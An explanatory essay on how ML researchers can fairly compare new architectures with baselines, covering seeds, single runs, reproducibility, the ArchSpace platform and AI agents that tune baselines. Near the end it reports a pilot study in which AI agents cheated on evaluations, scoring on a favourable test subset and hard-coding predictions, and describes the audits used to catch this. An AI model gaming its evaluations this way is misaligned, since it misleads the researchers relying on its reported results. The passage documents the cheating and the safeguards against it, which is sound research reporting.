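Reporting only the best seed inflates a score in the same way as reporting the best of 20 tuning trials. At the highest of Huang's noise floors, the best of five runs averages 0.8 points above the true mean.

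Choosing a seed by its validation score is legitimate when picking one network to use, but the benefit can be small. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained small classifiers to monitor a language model's internal activations, with 100 seeds per design. Choosing the seed with the best validation loss lowered the test loss by a median of only 0.003 compared with the median seed. The seed that did best on the test set often looked much better, but identifying it required the test answers.

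Researchers can rule out this kind of selection by choosing the seeds in advance. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared an LSTM with a network that has no memory, using the same 30 seeds for both, generated by a rule written down before training began.

### When only one run is affordable

Comparisons of large language models often use a single run of each because training is so expensive. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated seeds are uncommon for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In its own experiments at 1.3 billion parameters, one configuration trained normally with two seeds but diverged with a third, so a single run could have made it look either reliable or useless.

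One run of each network can reveal a large difference. If a network's score varies between runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, so it must exceed 1.96 · √2 · σ, or about 2.8σ, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. For Huang's classifiers, this threshold ranges from 0.36 to 1.9 points. Dufour and colleagues recommend treating FID gaps below about 1.3 per cent as inconclusive. For single runs, a threshold of about 3.5 per cent would be safer, because 1.3 per cent is only one standard deviation, and two runs of the same network would differ by more than that almost half the time.

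A single run doesn't show how much results vary, so researchers have to estimate σ from other runs. One option is to repeat a smaller version of the experiment. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) used four seeds for its smallest models only. The standard deviation of perplexity was at most 0.08, while the gaps between the two main designs were 0.40 to 1.05. This is strong evidence at that size, but applying the estimate to larger models assumes that they are no noisier. Dufour and colleagues found that relative noise stayed between 1 and 2 per cent across four model sizes, which gives that assumption some support. The estimate should at least come from the same dataset and metric.

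Another option is to repeat only the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used single runs for most of its experiments and three seeds for its main comparison, at 3 billion parameters. The large gains on two language benchmarks appeared with every seed, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

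How large a difference must be to count also depends on the metric. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data order fixed. Perplexity was relatively stable, but the paper describes it as an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

In Abu Ayyash's main result, an ordinary Transformer trained once had a perplexity of 17.31, while the three-part version averaged 16.17 over three seeds. If the baseline is as noisy as the new network, a t-test that allows for the small sample gives p ≈ 0.01. A single baseline run was enough to make a gap of 1.14 points convincing under those settings, but three runs of each version could not settle a gap of 0.08.

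## Who should retrain the baselines, and who can afford to?

The people who retrain a baseline have often invented a rival to it, so they gain if the baseline does badly. This can bias the comparison even if nobody cheats, because they are more likely to look for a bug when their own network scores surprisingly low than when the baseline does. Published scores have the advantage of coming from people who wanted the baseline to do well.

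In December 2025, the COSEAL research network, which studies how to choose and tune algorithms, published guidelines that list unequal tuning as a pitfall. Eimer and colleagues give the example of researchers who use 80 per cent of their compute on fine-tuning their own method and very little on the baselines.

Independent groups have incentives too, since a group can report that an old network still wins only if that network does well. Xiao and Zhang, for instance, gave search ranges for the classic graph networks they were defending but not for the newer CorGCN.

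### Do repeated results come out lower?

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) collected 549 scores that researchers had tried to reproduce under the original conditions. Thirty-six attempts produced no score, for example because the code didn't work. Of the other 513 scores, 77 matched the original exactly, 178 were better and 258 were worse. About three fifths of the differences were larger than 1 per cent, and a quarter were larger than 5 per cent.

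If better and worse results were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 times. This figure overstates the evidence, because the scores come from only 34 pairs of papers and one faulty rerun can lower many scores at once.

The people repeating the work may have run the models less well than the inventors did, or the inventors may have published their luckiest results, which even a perfect rerun would usually fail to match. Belz and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

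These studies were designed to check results rather than beat them, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the pattern. A retrained baseline that scores slightly below its published result is therefore weak evidence of careless or biased retraining. But inventors do seem to have an advantage with their own models. The review cites a 2019 study in which teams failed to reach the same conclusions in 24.9 per cent of attempts to reproduce their own results, compared with 56.7 per cent of attempts to reproduce another team's.

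### Reproducing the published score first

Retrainers can answer much of the objection by training the baseline twice, first with its published recipe and then under the protocol of the new comparison. Suppose the published score is 80.0 per cent:

| Published recipe, rerun | New protocol | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 79.9 | 81.3 | The code works, and the copied score would have been too weak a baseline |
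| 79.9 | 78.5 | The code works, but the new protocol suits the baseline badly or includes too little tuning |
| 78.4 | 78.5 | The code has a bug, the paper omits a detail, or the published score was lucky |

Anyone who retrains a baseline should decide in advance how close the new score must be to the original to count as a successful reproduction. Belz and colleagues describe four teams that tried to reproduce the same paper on automatic essay scoring. All four found similarly large deviations from the original scores, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

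Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, show what careful reporting can look like. Before testing whether AI agents could improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, they reproduced a baseline for each. They print the published and reproduced scores side by side, and explain the six gaps that were too large to be noise. Four of them were:

| Benchmark | Published | Reproduced | Reason for the gap |
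|---|---|---|---|
| CarbonGlobe (error, lower is better) | 0.571 | 0.604 | The original team chose its final weights using the test set |
| DART-Eval | 0.515 | 0.544 | The rerun trained all the weights, while the original used a cheaper method that trains only a few |
| MassSpecGym | 14.64 | 16.14 | The rerun chose its final weights by the benchmark's own metric instead of validation loss |
| GTPBD | 57.16 | 69.87 | The test images for five countries with difficult terrain were unavailable |

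Anyone who copied the published score in the last row would give a new network tested on the available images an advantage of nearly 13 points.

Ten of the 20 reproduced scores were better than the published ones, nine were worse and one was the same. This doesn't contradict the pattern Belz and colleagues found, because Zhong and colleagues included a benchmark only if they could match its published score closely enough or explain the difference.

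Reporting both scores also shows how much a conclusion depends on who ran the baseline. If a new network beats both the copied and retrained scores, poor retraining can't explain its lead. If it beats only the retrained score, readers need to know why the two scores differ.

The original authors can often help with retraining baselines, for instance by checking the code. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of several Transformer modifications to do this. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues report in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* that Raff's success rate in reproducing papers rose from 63.5 to 84 per cent after he contacted their authors.

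Gundersen and colleagues worked without such help because they thought a paper's documentation should be enough. They selected 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce the 22 whose data they could get, spending up to 40 hours on each. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven studies that shared both code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared data alone. With so few studies, chance could produce a gap this large about 6 per cent of the time.

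Poor documentation did little harm as long as the authors had shared their code. Raff found that released code is a weak sign of reproducibility, but he didn't use that code, so his finding doesn't contradict this. Running the inventors' code is usually the safer way to retrain a baseline.

The COSEAL guidelines recommend that retrainers use the same search procedure for every method and justify any exception. The search range should include each method's default values, so that it doesn't exclude the settings the method's inventors recommend. Eimer and colleagues also advise publishing the code, data and configurations, documenting the whole search, and having a co-author repeat a small version of the experiment before the full one starts. With complete search logs, readers can see whether the baseline was still improving when the search stopped.

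### What conferences have tried

Conferences have encouraged some of these practices. In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist, a code submission policy and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers. EMNLP adopted the checklist for its 2020 conference, and AAAI for its 2021 conference.

A checklist can make authors disclose how they tuned a baseline, but someone still has to judge whether they tuned it well. The language-resources conference LREC went further in 2020 with REPROLANG, a shared task in which teams reproduced 11 selected papers. They submitted their software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Reviewers ran the code and looked for results typed in by hand. Of 18 submissions, 11 met the requirements.

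Reviewing every paper this way would take an enormous amount of work. Submissions to ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026 (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*).

### What retraining costs

Many research groups can't afford to retrain every baseline properly. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to screen 207 papers on scientific benchmarks, and it classified only 43 per cent as having a suitable baseline that would train within six hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). Even a six-hour baseline needs 138 GPU-hours for 20 tuning trials and three final runs.

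One solution is to do the compute-intensive training once and let everyone reuse the results. For small networks, organisers can train every candidate in a fixed set and publish a table of scores. Eimer and colleagues also describe surrogate benchmarks, which predict the score of an untested configuration from those already measured. Tables and surrogates both let researchers without large computers compare search methods, although a surrogate can give a different ranking from real training. Neither can score an architecture outside the set it covers.

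### How ArchSpace shares the cost

ArchSpace, a public platform launched in November 2026, applies the same idea to new language-model architectures. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two baselines, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, and published the settings and losses for both. In both designs, every fourth layer uses full attention. The other layers are recurrent in Qwen3.5, while in OLMo3 they attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

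A contributor posts a proposal with a plan for a fair comparison, then submits the code, training logs and results, including failed trials. Volunteer reviewers check whether the experiments support the conclusion. An accepted architecture can become a baseline for later work.

The first stage trains small models with five compute budgets: 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. A budget C is the number of operations per token, M, times the number of training tokens, D:

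C = M · D

Under a fixed compute budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. With 407 million parameters, Qwen3.5 needs about 2.9 billion operations per token, so a budget of 10¹⁹ operations is enough for 3.4 billion tokens. The new architecture uses the same data, tokenizer and validation texts as its baseline.

Contributors choose one of three levels of search:

1. At the lowest level, they train one model per budget, with the model size, number of tokens, learning rate and batch size taken from the baseline.
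2. At the middle level, they try four to six model sizes per budget but keep the baseline's learning rates and batch sizes.
3. At the highest level, they also tune the learning rate and batch size for each model size, for example with four values of each.

They then fit a curve to the losses. At the lowest level it is

loss = L∞ + a · C^(−γ)

where L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and γ describe how quickly the rest shrinks. The other levels fit a more detailed formula that treats model size and training tokens separately. A new architecture counts as an improvement if its curve lies on the frontier, meaning that no baseline gets a lower loss for the same compute.

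The second stage tests whether the gain persists with longer training. Contributors train a model with about 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of long texts. They compare models only at the end of each stage, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls.

The table estimates the cost of each step, assuming that one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

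| Step | Training runs | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, lowest level | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 100 |
| First stage, middle level | 20–30 | 6–9 × 10²⁰ | 400–600 |
| First stage, highest level | 320–480 | 0.9–1.4 × 10²² | 6,400–9,600 |
| Second stage, reused settings | 1 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1,000 |
| Second stage, full search for Qwen3.5 | 11, plus shorter runs on long texts | 1.6 × 10²² | 11,000 |

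A group with eight GPUs could finish the lowest level in half a day and the second level, with reused settings, in less than a week. The highest level would take five to seven weeks, though runs that differ only in budget can share much of their training, which reduces the compute needed.

### Does the cheapest level favour the baseline?

The lowest level is a shared recipe tuned for the baseline, so it could handicap a new architecture. Wang and colleagues recommend it only for architectures similar to the baseline. Because they tuned both baselines fully, their results allow a rough test. Suppose OLMo3 were the new architecture and Qwen3.5 the baseline. Applying the rules of the lowest level to the model sizes they trained gives these settings:

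| Budget | OLMo3 model | Learning rate and batch size reused from Qwen3.5 | Best found for OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 176M | 0.005, 256K tokens | The same |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 176M | 0.002, 512K | The same |
| 10¹⁹ | 346M | 0.002, 512K | The same |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 614M | 0.003, 512K | 0.002, 512K |
| 10²⁰ | 1.0B | 0.002, 1M | 0.001, 512K |

The rules give OLMo3's best model size at every budget, and its best learning rate and batch size at three of the five. The formula fitted to OLMo3's results predicts that reusing Qwen3.5's settings would raise OLMo3's loss by about 0.009 at 3 × 10¹⁹ and by almost nothing at 10²⁰. Qwen3.5 leads by about 0.03 at both budgets, so reusing its settings would somewhat exaggerate its lead at 3 × 10¹⁹ but wouldn't change the winner.

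So for these two designs, the lowest level is only slightly unfair. It would be less reliable for a change that improves the loss by only 0.01, or for a design that differs more from its baseline. Even the highest level tunes only the model size, learning rate and batch size. Weight decay stays at 0.1 for most of the weights, and nobody retunes the optimiser's other settings.

The comparison could also put the baseline at a disadvantage. At three of the five budgets, including the largest, the best learning rate for Qwen3.5 was the highest one tried, so a wider search might have improved its results.

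The second stage has a clearer problem, because Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for Qwen3.5 but reused its recipe for OLMo3 without tuning. Tuning mattered at this length. The learning rate predicted from the small models gave the highest loss of the 11 Qwen3.5 pretraining runs, 2.512, and a rate nearly four times as high gave the lowest, 2.488. OLMo3 finished at 2.537 and might also have improved with its own search. Contributors may tune their own models at this stage, so someone who tuned a modified OLMo3 and compared it with the stored baseline would have an unfair advantage. For a fair comparison, they would need to tune OLMo3 as well, which would take about ten times as much compute as a single run.

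### Models that outsiders can't retrain

Outsiders can't retrain the largest language models because they lack the compute and usually the data. They can re-evaluate the finished models, as some developers do for their release reports, but re-evaluation can't show why one model is better than another.

If the developer has published the architecture, outsiders can also train small versions of it. ArchSpace does this with Qwen3.5, using public data. The result applies to the design at that size and may not hold for larger models, since Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking of Transformer modifications changed with size.

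Fitted curves make the extrapolation more systematic, but they may not be precise enough to compare architectures. Wang and colleagues tested their curves on four larger training runs, with up to about ten times the largest budget used for fitting, and every predicted loss was within 0.5 per cent of the measured one. The curves predict nearly equal losses at 10²¹ operations, 2.471 for Qwen3.5 and 2.473 for OLMo3. But in the largest test of each architecture, the prediction was 0.3 per cent too high for Qwen3.5 and 0.5 per cent too low for OLMo3. Correcting for errors of that size would give Qwen3.5 a lead of about 0.02.

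The developers could answer many of these questions, since they often run such comparisons before choosing a design. Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely say in their public reports which ideas worked, which they abandoned and why.

### Simple baselines built by AI

AI agents, which can write code, run experiments and revise their approach, may make strong baselines much cheaper to build. Ellington and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to build baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper had proposed a deep-learning method. The agent made five attempts at each task. For each attempt it wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors and used no pretrained weights.

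They measured how much of the deep network's advantage over a trivial rule, such as always predicting the average, each baseline recovered:

strength = (simple baseline − trivial rule) / (deep network − trivial rule)

The median strength was 95.5 per cent, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the typical baseline matched or beat the deep network. The agent did worst on tasks that supplied raw sequences or molecular structures. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no score. Counting those as zero lowers the mean strength from 85.7 to 79.6 per cent but leaves the median unchanged.

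A deep network can be a useful improvement even when the simple baseline has a strength of 95 per cent. If the trivial rule is right 50 per cent of the time, the simple baseline 88 per cent and the deep network 90 per cent, the baseline's strength is 38/40, or 95 per cent, but the deep network makes one-sixth fewer errors.

The study also relies on copied scores for the deep networks. The agent's task descriptions often included the score the deep network had reached, though not the test answers. "Simple" is a loose description, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library.

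These baselines are a useful check on whether a paper needed deep learning at all, but finding out which of two neural architectures is better requires stronger versions of both.

### Can agents tune an existing baseline?

Zhong and colleagues gave agents the 20 baselines they had reproduced, along with eight GPUs and 12 hours for each benchmark. At least one of the four agents improved each baseline. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent on average, improved scores by a mean of 10.4 per cent, mostly through familiar techniques such as better learning-rate schedules and larger networks.

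The baselines were not all neglected. The original authors had tuned ten of the 20, seven of them with an explicit hyperparameter search. To find out how much tuning alone could add, Zhong and colleagues repeated six of the benchmarks with the agent limited to hyperparameter search:

| Benchmark | Original authors' tuning | Gain with any change allowed (%) | Gain from search alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
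| ATAT | Tuned on validation data | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DART-Eval | None | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| TIDMAD | None | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| CheMixHub | Hyperparameter search | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench | Hyperparameter search | 45.9 | 4.3 |
| PFDelta | Hyperparameter search | 47.9 | 4.6 |

Search alone recovered nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, but only about a tenth on the last three. The share was smaller on Mars-Bench and PFDelta because the agent found much larger gains by other means, replacing the network on Mars-Bench and changing the loss on PFDelta. Earlier tuning doesn't explain the difference, because search improved both of those scores by more than it improved the scores of the two untuned baselines.

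The search-only version is the relevant one for comparing architectures because it leaves the baseline's network unchanged. Each network should get the same agent, instructions and compute. A new architecture that beats a published baseline by 3 or 4 per cent might lose that lead after a 12-hour search, even if the baseline's authors had already tuned it.

Agents also need supervision. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated severely on five of 12 tasks, including by calculating scores on a favourable part of the test set and writing predictions directly into the code. For the main experiments, they hid the test data, had a separate agent calculate the scores and used a third agent to audit the logs. The audits found no cheating, although they could have missed subtler kinds.

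Results can also vary widely between runs of the same agent. In four unrestricted runs on PFDelta, the gains were 64, 65, 33 and 29 per cent, because the agent found the better loss in only two of them. Search-only runs may vary less, but researchers who rely on an agent to tune two architectures should still run the search more than once for each.
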